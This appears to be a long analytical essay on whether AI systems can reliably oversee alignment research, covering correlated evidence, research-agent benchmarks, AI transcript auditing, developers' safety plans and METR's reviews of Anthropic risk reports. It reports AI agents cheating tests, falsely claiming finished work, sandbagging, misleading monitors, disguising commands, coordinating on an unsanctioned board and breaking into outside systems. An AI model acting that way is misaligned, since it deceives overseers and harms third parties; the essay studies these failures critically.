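People get such judgements wrong too. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, without good evidence. But Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI-written research to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, as in the earlier example where polished wrong answers slowly replaced right ones. AI agents also make mistakes reviewers wouldn't think to look for. An agent might call a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents also write much faster than people can read, which pushes reviewers to hurry.

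In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Physicists moved away from the aether theory after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, the developer may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do these tasks well the first time.

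That last step is the most open to dispute, because developers do learn from models that misbehave without causing a catastrophe. The argument therefore applies mainly to models so capable that one serious failure could be irreversible. The claim that AI errors will be harder to find is also a prediction, and it is hard to test because missed errors can't be counted until someone finds them. Some of the evidence for it comes from coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on such tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing them in 29% of samples. People caught those cases, so they are evidence that models produce misleading work, but not that such work gets past careful review.

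### Ten studies and one assumption

Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a new model is safe and runs ten studies. A safe model passes every study, and an unsafe one passes any given study half the time. If the studies are independent, each pass doubles the odds that the model is safe, so passing all ten raises the odds to 1,024 to 1 and leaves about a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe.

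But all ten studies may rest on one assumption, so that an unsafe model that passes one passes them all. In that case the last nine studies add nothing, the odds that the model is safe are only 2 to 1, and the chance that it is unsafe is 33%. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example without numbers, in which ten papers all assume the same theory of why agents behave as they do.

Real evidence probably lies somewhere between these extremes. If q is the chance that an unsafe model would pass everything, then with even odds at the start,

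$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{ten passes}) = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

The two middle rows of the table assume that the ten studies are independent if their shared assumption is true, but that every model passes all ten if it is false.

| Relation between the ten studies | Chance that an unsafe model passes all ten | Chance that the model is unsafe after ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0.1% | 0.1% |
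| Shared assumption with a 1% chance of being false | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Shared assumption with a 10% chance of being false | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| All ten always give the same result | 50% | 33% |

If the assumption has a 10% chance of being false, ninety more studies that rely on it would lower the risk only from 9.2% to 9.1%. A single study that doesn't rely on it would lower the risk to 4.8%. AI agents can produce an enormous number of studies, but these help very little unless they would fail for different reasons.

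Separate safety studies may well fail for the same reasons. Copies of one agent have the same weights and training, and even models from different companies share many of their errors. Human reviewers share biases, and research teams borrow each other's methods. Some connections are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique for looking inside a model, but others don't show up when researchers compare studies two at a time. For example, study A might be wrong if one coin lands heads, B if a second coin lands heads, and C if the coins match. The errors of any two studies are independent, yet all three studies are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as if all three were independent.

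The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed models couldn't do so becomes unreliable at once.

### Why debate doesn't combine the evidence

Debate and similar methods divide a hard question into easier ones and rely on the answers being easy to put back together. That is reasonable for a deductive argument. If every step is right, so is the conclusion, so an honest debater can rebut a bad argument by pointing to one wrong step.

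In the example of the ten studies, the judge could examine any study and correctly find that it doubles the odds. The mistake is in multiplying the ten results together, so she won't find it by checking any single study. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols are not suitable for overall safety assessments, because the answers to the smaller questions are probabilities that are related in complicated ways.

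A debater could still object that the studies share an assumption, which would help a judge who had overlooked it. But the judge would then have to decide how likely the assumption is to be false. In the table, the risk is about eight times higher if that chance is 10% than if it is 1%, and a quotation or calculation is unlikely to settle which figure is right. If neither debater has noticed the shared assumption, the judge won't hear about it.

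The smaller questions can also be hard to judge. For example, experts may disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a new agent. Dividing the question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues leave open how often this is true in alignment research.

One way around the problem is to rely on less evidence. An agent could pick out the few most important papers, but the result would depend on the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a small number of new studies, which people could read properly. Developers would score the new studies by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. A shared assumption would probably survive this process, because the score rewards reproducing the original conclusions whether or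 not they are true. But people are more likely to notice the assumption when they have only a few studies to read.

They also propose testing agents on forecasts of events whose outcomes are connected. This looks like a more promising first step because the outcomes eventually become known and the test measures the skill that existing methods lack.

### Research with a score

Automated alignment research has done best on problems where a benchmark can score the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training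 method, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score from a separate evaluator. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while the humans closed 20%. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

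The comparison favoured the agents. People had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The best of many noisy scores overstates how good the method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the winner would look more than five points better than it was. Luck of that size can't explain a 65-point lead on deception, but the agents' freedom to keep trying may explain much of it. Chen and colleagues read the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

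Choosing the benchmarks is the part that is hard to supervise, and the same experiment gives a small example of how it can go wrong. In all ten cases, the reported method made the model worse at following instructions, and in five the model's score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Every method still passed the check on general abilities, without any agent needing to cheat, because the check used too few questions to confirm a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

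Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Others disguised training data that copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the AI monitor that approved their code. None of the confirmed attempts became a reported result, though the researchers warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

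Another test comes closer to the chain of agents that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, using some 2,400 examples, it raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released after full alignment training. The score came from Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another in invented scenarios and an AI judge grades the behaviour. The result is impressive, but it depends on the judge grading accurately.

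Models are also becoming good at planning experiments towards a fixed goal. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had a separate coding agent run the experiments the models designed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is real research skill, but the researchers had already chosen the problems and defined success.

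### Research without one

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements in which the researcher was highly confident. The benchmark uses 92 pairs in which a confident researcher rated one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time on these pairs. Because the pairs are unusually clear cases, that figure doesn't measure the general reliability of expert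 judgement.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen answer 60% of the time, and the others did no better than guessing. Baig and colleagues point out that the others included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between the best model and the human estimate is more likely to be real.

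Part of the failure may be easy to fix. Claude Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. The researchers instructed both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points. This suggests that the models' errors came from not following the instruction as much as from a lack of research judgement, though 18 pairs are too few to be sure.

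The researchers also judged the proposals fairly quickly, with 90 minutes to read all 15 and 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes for each. The benchmark uses their opinions as the correct answers, rather than results from carrying out the proposed research, so a model that disagrees with them could be right. A model that scored 100% could replace experienced researchers as a source of quick feedback, but it would also repeat whatever mistakes they share.

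*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a standard that doesn't depend on a panel's opinions. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals from literature that ended in 2025, and the researchers compared these with what the same fields published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities in both the literature they cited and the ideas they proposed. But a proposal can be good even if nobody publishes anything like it within a year, so the comparison mostly measures how well models anticipate other researchers.

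Together, these results support handing the scored work to AI systems so that people have more time for the rest. frmsaul (2026) makes this case in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* and lists some of what remains, such as deciding which measures matter and predicting whether a safety technique will still work on smarter models. An overall safety assessment depends on these same questions.

### When AI agents read the records

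Investigators already rely on AI agents to interpret safety evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents weren't supposed to communicate, but about 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attempt to find out what had happened. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too much to read, so they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents", using roughly $400,000 of free computing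 credits.

The investigators found some problems by questioning their data and making repeat visits. After their first visit they asked OpenAI how it had put the datasets together, and after their second they pointed out gaps, which led OpenAI to supply a fuller set of transcripts. On the third visit they discovered that "PHASEONE", a central term they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name, usually that of the agent coordinating much of the work. They also found that their AI classifier was especially bad at separating attempts to fool the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories.

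Other errors would be harder to find this way. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) collects several of METR's warnings. One is that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models OpenAI had run in the test, so it may have shared some blind spots with the agents it reviewed. METR also acknowledged that its method offered no protection against deceptive analysis agents. The transcripts themselves weren't fully reliable. In roughly 7% of those METR evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale.

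These weaknesses probably matter little for conclusions about the main events, which left thousands of messages behind. They matter more for conclusions about the agents' motives and how common each kind of behaviour was, because those depend on how a reviewer interprets long stretches of text.

Hall and Thompson measured how reliably AI reviewers judged transcripts that people had already labelled. At a false alarm rate of 5% on harmless transcripts, the best reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging came from models that researchers had told to sabotage a task, so sandbagging that arises without such instructions might look different.

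A false-alarm rate of 5% is a serious problem when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. The reviewer catches 80 of them, misses 20 and raises 495 false alarms, so only about 14% of the transcripts it flags contain any sandbagging. Hall and Thompson conclude that such reviewers are much better suited to estimating how common a behaviour is than to catching every case. If F is the share of transcripts the reviewer flags, the true share p is

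$$p = \frac{F - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05}$$

In the example, F is 5.75%, which correctly gives 1%. But this estimate is fragile too. If the false-alarm rate were really 5.5%, the same number of flags would imply that only about 0.3% of the transcripts contained sandbagging. Anyone who uses AI reviewers to estimate rare misbehaviour therefore needs to know the reviewers' error rates very precisely, which requires checking many transcripts by hand.

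### Can alignment research correct itself like other sciences?

Carlsmith is more optimistic in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. Some research tries to improve a metric. Some resembles ordinary science, where no single metric is decisive but experiments can test an interpretation and suggest new predictions. For conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts about the distant future, people can only think and argue. He believes people have a strong record of judging ordinary science but a weak record of judging conceptual research, and that much alignment research is ordinary science.

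He also aims first for AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers, so overseers would have to judge research at a level people already reach rather than superhuman work. Those systems could then run huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods, how training carries over to new situations, and ways to look inside models. The results would make conceptual work easier to evaluate. He expects companies that want to automate biology or physics to put a lot of effort into evaluation too, because they will face similar problems.

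This is a good reply for single experiments, and the work on measurable failures supports it. But Carlsmith notes that people usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do sound research, and they may lack it for a model. He also accepts that any adequate safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. This step worries Bowkis and colleagues most. Even if better automated experiments turned ten weak studies into ten excellent ones, someone would still have to work out which assumptions the studies share.

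Another option is to replace as much judgement as possible with tests that anyone can rerun. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes an AI assistant that turns a question about a model into a short program. To look for sandbagging, for example, the program would give the model 20 tasks twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once unlabelled. A second model would rate the answers from 0 to 10, and an average drop of more than 1.5 points under the label would count as sandbagging. People could inspect the program and run it themselves, but they would still have to judge whether it tests the right thing. If a sandbagging model recognised the tasks as a test even without the label, it would do equally badly both times, and the program would not detect the sandbagging.

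The history of science is a broader reason for hope, since scientists have repeatedly settled on truths that nobody could verify when they started. Experiments and working inventions rewarded correct ideas. Peer review is the closest parallel to training against a judge, because it rewards ideas that other researchers approve of, and its record is less encouraging. In some fields, researchers learned to produce publishable results that others could not reproduce. Bowkis and colleagues similarly think self-correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where they are harder to verify.

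Much scientific progress also seems to depend on people who care about a problem, work on it for years and report their failures honestly. Developers could try to train models to work this way, but they would need to know whether the models had become honest or had only learned to appear honest.

Markets may be a more useful analogy, because investors can reward a good idea long before it is proven. Similarly, developers could train AI models to forecast results, then reward research that changes those forecasts. This would work only if enough of the forecasts could eventually be checked. Researchers can find out within weeks whether one training method beats another, but they might not learn whether a model would turn against its developers, given the chance, until it had done so.

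## Which safety plans depend on it, and what is hidden when the dependence goes unstated?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published safety plans in which AI systems help people supervise more capable AI systems. Their researchers usually call this an open problem, but some of the companies' decisions about their current models already rely on AI supervision. When nobody states that reliance, the weaknesses that come with it are easy to miss.

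### What developers have written

In July 2023, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced OpenAI's superalignment team. They wanted to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, using 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. They planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run many copies of it to work out how to align stronger systems. They would train it with AI help in evaluating its work, search automatically for bad behaviour, and test the process by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether their checks caught them. They said openly that oversight was unsolved and that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

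The team produced the weak-to-strong experiments described earlier, but it lasted less than a year. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had become a lower priority than products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Because the plan ended over priorities, its end isn't evidence about whether the method would have worked.

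In 2025, Shah and colleagues described Google DeepMind's two lines of defence against a model that pursues the wrong goals. The first is to try to train a model that doesn't, using scalable oversight, which they call "amplified oversight". It aims to provide feedback as good as a person would give if she understood all the model's reasons and had unlimited time to think. The second, in case that fails, is to limit the model's access and have other AI systems monitor it. Shah and colleagues say the approach still has many open research problems.

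OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* includes the principles that safety methods should become more effective as models become more capable, and that people should be able to supervise systems that exceed human abilities. OpenAI would still need a method that meets these requirements. Later that year, the company wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that doing so requires more technical work. OpenAI already uses an automated reviewer to check every proposed change to its internal code.

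Anthropic's clearest account is *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, adapted for the public from an internal document. He defines the problem of overseeing smarter systems as a lack of ground truth. If a person can read a transcript and see what is wrong with it, developers can fix the problem and check again. With a smarter system, the flaw may be too subtle for a person to find. Hubinger therefore wants oversight that can scale "in an unsupervised manner", without correct answers from people.

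*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) depends on the assumption less directly. It calls for slower progress in capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He isn't writing about oversight in particular, and he also hopes to learn a lot from looking inside models. But if AI systems do much of the research in that extra time, someone still has to tell the good research from the bad.

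### The plan as an argument

The premises of OpenAI's 2023 plan are reconstructed below because OpenAI never listed them. The reconstruction also covers the newer idea of having each generation of models help align the next.

| Premise | Does it need the oversight assumption? |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers can train a model to do alignment research about as well as a good human researcher. | Yes. Training has to reward sound research over research that only looks sound. |
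| 2. They can tell whether this model is honestly trying to do the research well. | Yes. A model that holds back or misleads them must not pass. |
| 3. Many copies of the model find methods that would align a more capable one. | No. This depends on how hard the research is. |
| 4. Developers can tell which of the proposed methods work. | Yes. They have to judge the research before relying on it. |
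| 5. After applying the methods, they can tell whether the more capable model is safe enough to do the next round of research. | Yes. This is a decision about deployment. |
| 6. Premises 3 to 5 stay true as models become more capable than any person. | Yes, with a growing capability gap between people and models. |
| 7. No model does irreversible harm along the way, and there is enough time to finish. | Partly. Monitoring needs it, but the amount of time doesn't. |
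| Conclusion: Developers can align superintelligent AI. | |

Summarizing this plan as "AI will help us solve alignment" mostly draws attention to premise 3. That premise is also the easiest to believe, because agents already find good methods when a benchmark scores those methods. But a developer could prove premise 3 and still have no way of knowing which of the resulting methods to use.

The premises also differ in how soon anyone can test them. Researchers can study the first two with today's models. Premise 6 concerns models that don't exist yet, so the evidence for it has to come from trends and theory.

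Other tools could replace oversight in some places. A proof checker could settle any part of premise 4 that can be stated as a theorem. Hubinger hopes that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, will help with premises 2 and 5. He argues that a more capable model can get better at acting aligned during a test, but doesn't clearly get better at doing so without thinking about the test. His hope is reasonable, although the detector that Wen and colleagues tried had little success.

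### Each overseer vouches for the next

Under Premise 5, every approved model joins the team that approves its successor. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, finds this partly circular. In *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research*, he sums up the argument as "this system is safe because the system we used as an assistant was safe" and compares it to a proof by induction without a base case. Each approval relies on the previous model being safe, so the chain has to start with a model that people have found to be safe without relying on another AI system.

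In November 2025, Hubinger thought people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly. They used AI help on long transcripts because there was so much to read, and he didn't think the content was too hard for them. He also considered most current models fairly well aligned. If he was right, developers could check one of those models thoroughly by hand and use it as the base case for the chain.

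But direct review finds only misbehaviour that reviewers can see. Hubinger notes that the misaligned models found so far were easy to catch, because they wrote out their bad reasoning and misbehaved in invented scenarios. He expects later models to hide misbehaviour better, since models are already improving at recognising tests. So the base case is plausible but not established, and establishing it may become harder with each new generation of models.

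Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from Claude models. This can be useful because a model may find a gap in the argument that people missed. But its criticism would be more informative than its approval, because a safe model and a well-disguised unsafe one could both call the assessment reasonable.

### Separate safeguards with the same judge

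Two safeguards are much better than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose training leaves a model misaligned 10% of the time, and a monitor misses 10% of misaligned models. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail 1% of the time.

Now suppose that the developer used the same AI judge to grade the model during training and to monitor it afterwards. Training has removed the misbehaviour that the judge detects, so what remains is mostly misbehaviour that it misses. If it misses 60% of the models that are still misaligned after training, both safeguards fail 6% of the time. A diagram of the system would look the same in both cases, with one box for training and another for monitoring.

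Arguments can share a weak point in the same way. Anthropic supports its assessment of misalignment with eight claims. Claim 1 is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Several later claims depend on it. If models can't hide misbehaviour well, finding no severe misalignment in earlier models is good evidence, and so is a clean alignment assessment of the new ones. Monitoring is also more likely to catch an attempt to do harm. If Claim 1 is false, all of these arguments are weaker.

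Here Anthropic did state the dependence. It put the claim first, and the first limitation it lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Readers can therefore see which claim to challenge, which is much better than giving them eight claims that seem independent.

Some safeguards don't need an AI judge. Running a model on a computer without an internet connection limits what it can do, whether or not anybody understands its plans. These safeguards fail in other ways. In four tests of hacking skill, Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them, and they broke into real companies' systems.

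### Failure that looks like success

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also describes how the company found those four cases. Anthropic had AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts, and it disclosed three incidents on July 30. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, it came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Until then, the search had appeared complete.

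Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is fairly reassuring about break-ins, which leave clear traces. It would be less reassuring about something like a slightly dishonest research summary, because Claude might not recognise a fault it tends to commit itself.

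Conventional safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had failed to notice, and later disclosed, an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to catch requests about chemical and biological weapons.

How much a clean record proves depends on how likely the overseer was to notice a problem. Let p be the chance of a serious problem before the check and c the chance that the check would catch it. If the check finds nothing,

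$$P(\text{problem} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}$$

Suppose the risk of a problem, p, is 10% before a check. A clean result lowers it to 1.1% if the check catches 90% of problems, to 5.3% if it catches half, and only to 8.2% if it catches a fifth. In all three cases, the developer can report only that nobody found a problem. A developer who publishes that clean record without estimating c, the share of problems the check catches, has left out the more important number.

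Estimating c is hard, because misbehaviour that a model hides on purpose may be much harder to catch than misbehaviour that developers plant as a test. Similarly, Irving thinks that most oversight experiments since the 2020 debate study have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. If he is right, the fact that later studies rarely report such arguments is only weak evidence that they are rare.

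Good scores can mislead in the same way. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views.

### No result that would make developers stop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. I have no reason to doubt his sincerity, and the argument here doesn't depend on doubting it.

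The commitment is to stop after a change of belief, but it doesn't specify what evidence would cause that change. OpenAI's 2023 announcement set a deadline and committed a share of computing power, but it also didn't specify what experimental result would count as failure.

Without such a result, a developer can explain away any failure. It can say that the judge was too weak when a debate experiment fails, or that the next version will be better when a monitor misses an attack. Each explanation may be correct, but by accepting them all, the developer could continue with a plan whatever the evidence.

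A useful stopping rule would specify a test, a threshold and a consequence. For example, a developer could plant serious flaws in 200 safety studies and have its reviewers check the studies with all their usual AI help. If the reviewers missed more than 10 of the flaws, the developer would not use AI-written safety research to approve the next model. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but the developer would have to choose it before seeing the result.

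Developers have some reasons to avoid fixed rules. A threshold that seems sensible today may measure the wrong thing in a year, and a company under pressure can train its models to pass the test. A rule also has to be precise enough for outsiders to apply, and Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove.

A capability threshold is a weak safeguard if informed parties can look at the same models and disagree about whether they have crossed it. This happened with Anthropic's early warning threshold for models that speed up AI development, which Anthropic updated between its two risk reports of 2026. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic had judged the model's abilities mainly from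 a survey of 16 staff. After the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

### METR's review as a test case

Anthropic's August report put the risk from misalignment at "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. It covered the company's models as of July 15, 2026, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model used only internally. In October, METR gave its opinion of that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Barnes and Christiano had identified the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

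Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

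The reason for a low rating matters a lot for what happens next. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being seriously misaligned and, if it is, a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards. The risk is

$$0.20 \times 0.01 = 0.2\%$$

If a more capable successor has a 30% chance of succeeding, the risk becomes 6%, even though the developer's oversight is as good as before. These numbers are invented, but they show why a low risk rating that rests on limited capabilities is almost no evidence of how good the oversight is, and why the rating stops being valid as models improve.

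In 2025, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because the model wasn't very capable. It also thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. The following March, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how well Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 could detect misalignment, because the model might have recognised the tests. So the doubts about detection have lasted through several generations of models, while the models have become much more capable.

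Amodei shares this worry. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he wrote in September that a group of similarly misaligned but more capable agents could have done catastrophic damage, and that such a group might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

Jurkovic and colleagues based METR's review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review shows that Anthropic's written case was too weak to rule out misalignment, but evidence the reviewers didn't see could have made the case stronger or weaker. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, which should make later reviews more informative.

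### Why developers might go ahead anyway

Researchers don't have to believe the oversight assumption to work on it. They can treat it as a hypothesis, build methods that would work if it were true, and see where those methods fail. Most experiments in this field do this. That fully justifies the research, but it doesn't justify a company releasing a model in reliance on the same hypothesis, because other people are then harmed if it is false.

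A partial improvement can also be worth having. Krueger, despite his doubts, suggests having people judge a system once without AI help and once with it, and deploying the system only if they find it safe both times. An AI assistant used this way can add objections, but even a useless one could not get a system approved that people would have rejected without help. This assumes that people try as hard on the unaided judgement as they would if it were the only one, and they may relax if they know a second check is coming.

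The benefit is less certain when a company uses AI help to replace human review or to justify a riskier use. If a better monitor halves the share of harmful actions that get through, and the company responds by giving its agents four times as many chances to do harm, the total harm doubles.

Another reply is that deployment reveals errors. Amodei thinks it made little sense to slow down in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weaker models of that time. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. The incidents of 2026 support him, because they exposed real problems without a catastrophe, and according to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic then reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

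That works for errors that people eventually see and can survive. Hubinger accepts that developers will probably deal with problems they can detect and measure. He worries about harder problems, which he thinks they haven't met yet. The models on record so far were bad at hiding, so they provide little evidence about how quickly anyone would notice one that was good at it.

The most ambitious reply is that today's methods only have to work until AI systems find better ones. If people can supervise a model that is about as good as a human researcher, that model might solve the next part of the problem. Hubinger calls this "a very good plan" and wants Anthropic to follow it, but he gives several reasons not to rely on it alone. People will probably still be doing much of the research when the hard problems come up. Aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of them. Developers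 who haven't worked on those problems won't know what to ask for or how to judge the answers. And the automated researcher may need more time than a race between companies allows.

This reply has the advantage of lowering the standard that oversight has to meet. But someone has to judge when the old methods have stopped working and whether the new ones are better. Those judgements are about alignment research, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that people could get them wrong even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

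### Who would rely on it

Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of superintelligent AI for more than two decades, debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. In gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky opens by saying that aligning superintelligence is beyond "current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signals strong disagreement.

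Yudkowsky had given some of his reasons in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list. He argued that human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, and that a system trained on their ratings will learn those mistakes too. He also argued that people can't inspect the output of a much smarter system and work out whether its consequences will be good. He doubted that setting AI systems against each other would help for long, because sufficiently advanced ones could cooperate.

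Irving accepts much of Yudkowsky's diagnosis, including that human judges make systematic errors and that nobody has proved oversight would work. But he thinks the missing theory is worth looking for. They seem to disagree largely about whether people can find and apply a solution in time, which existing experiments can't settle. A good theorem about realistic training would support Irving's view, while continued failure would support Yudkowsky's only gradually, because there would always be another idea to try.

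Hubinger's view is between them. He thinks alignment is quite possibly about as hard as the Apollo programme was, and doubts that it is as hard as settling P versus NP. He lists scalable oversight among several lines of work that developers need, along with interpretability and better predictions of how training generalises. He worries most about training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Such training rewards models for gathering resources and influence, and a model with lasting goals of its own would have a reason to fake good behaviour until training was over. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20 to 25%, and in late 2025 he still considered it the most concerning threat.

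Christiano's doubts are striking because he helped invent RLHF, debate and amplification. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%. He also thought that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to detect when things started to go wrong. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

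By Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out the rest as they improve. Several approaches could do better together than any one alone. If three independent approaches each had a 40% chance of working, there would be a 78% chance that at least one worked. But developers would also have to know which one had worked, which would require good oversight.

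Krueger would avoid the problem by not building systems that need this kind of supervision, such as an AI chief executive, an example others often use to motivate scalable oversight. He would restrict AI to simpler behaviour that people feel able to judge competently, either unaided or with conventional tools, and he wants broad agreement against anything more ambitious. To him, scalable oversight looks mostly like research into making AI more capable, because its main use is to train models for tasks they otherwise couldn't learn. He is also wary of the excuse that someone else will do the work anyway.

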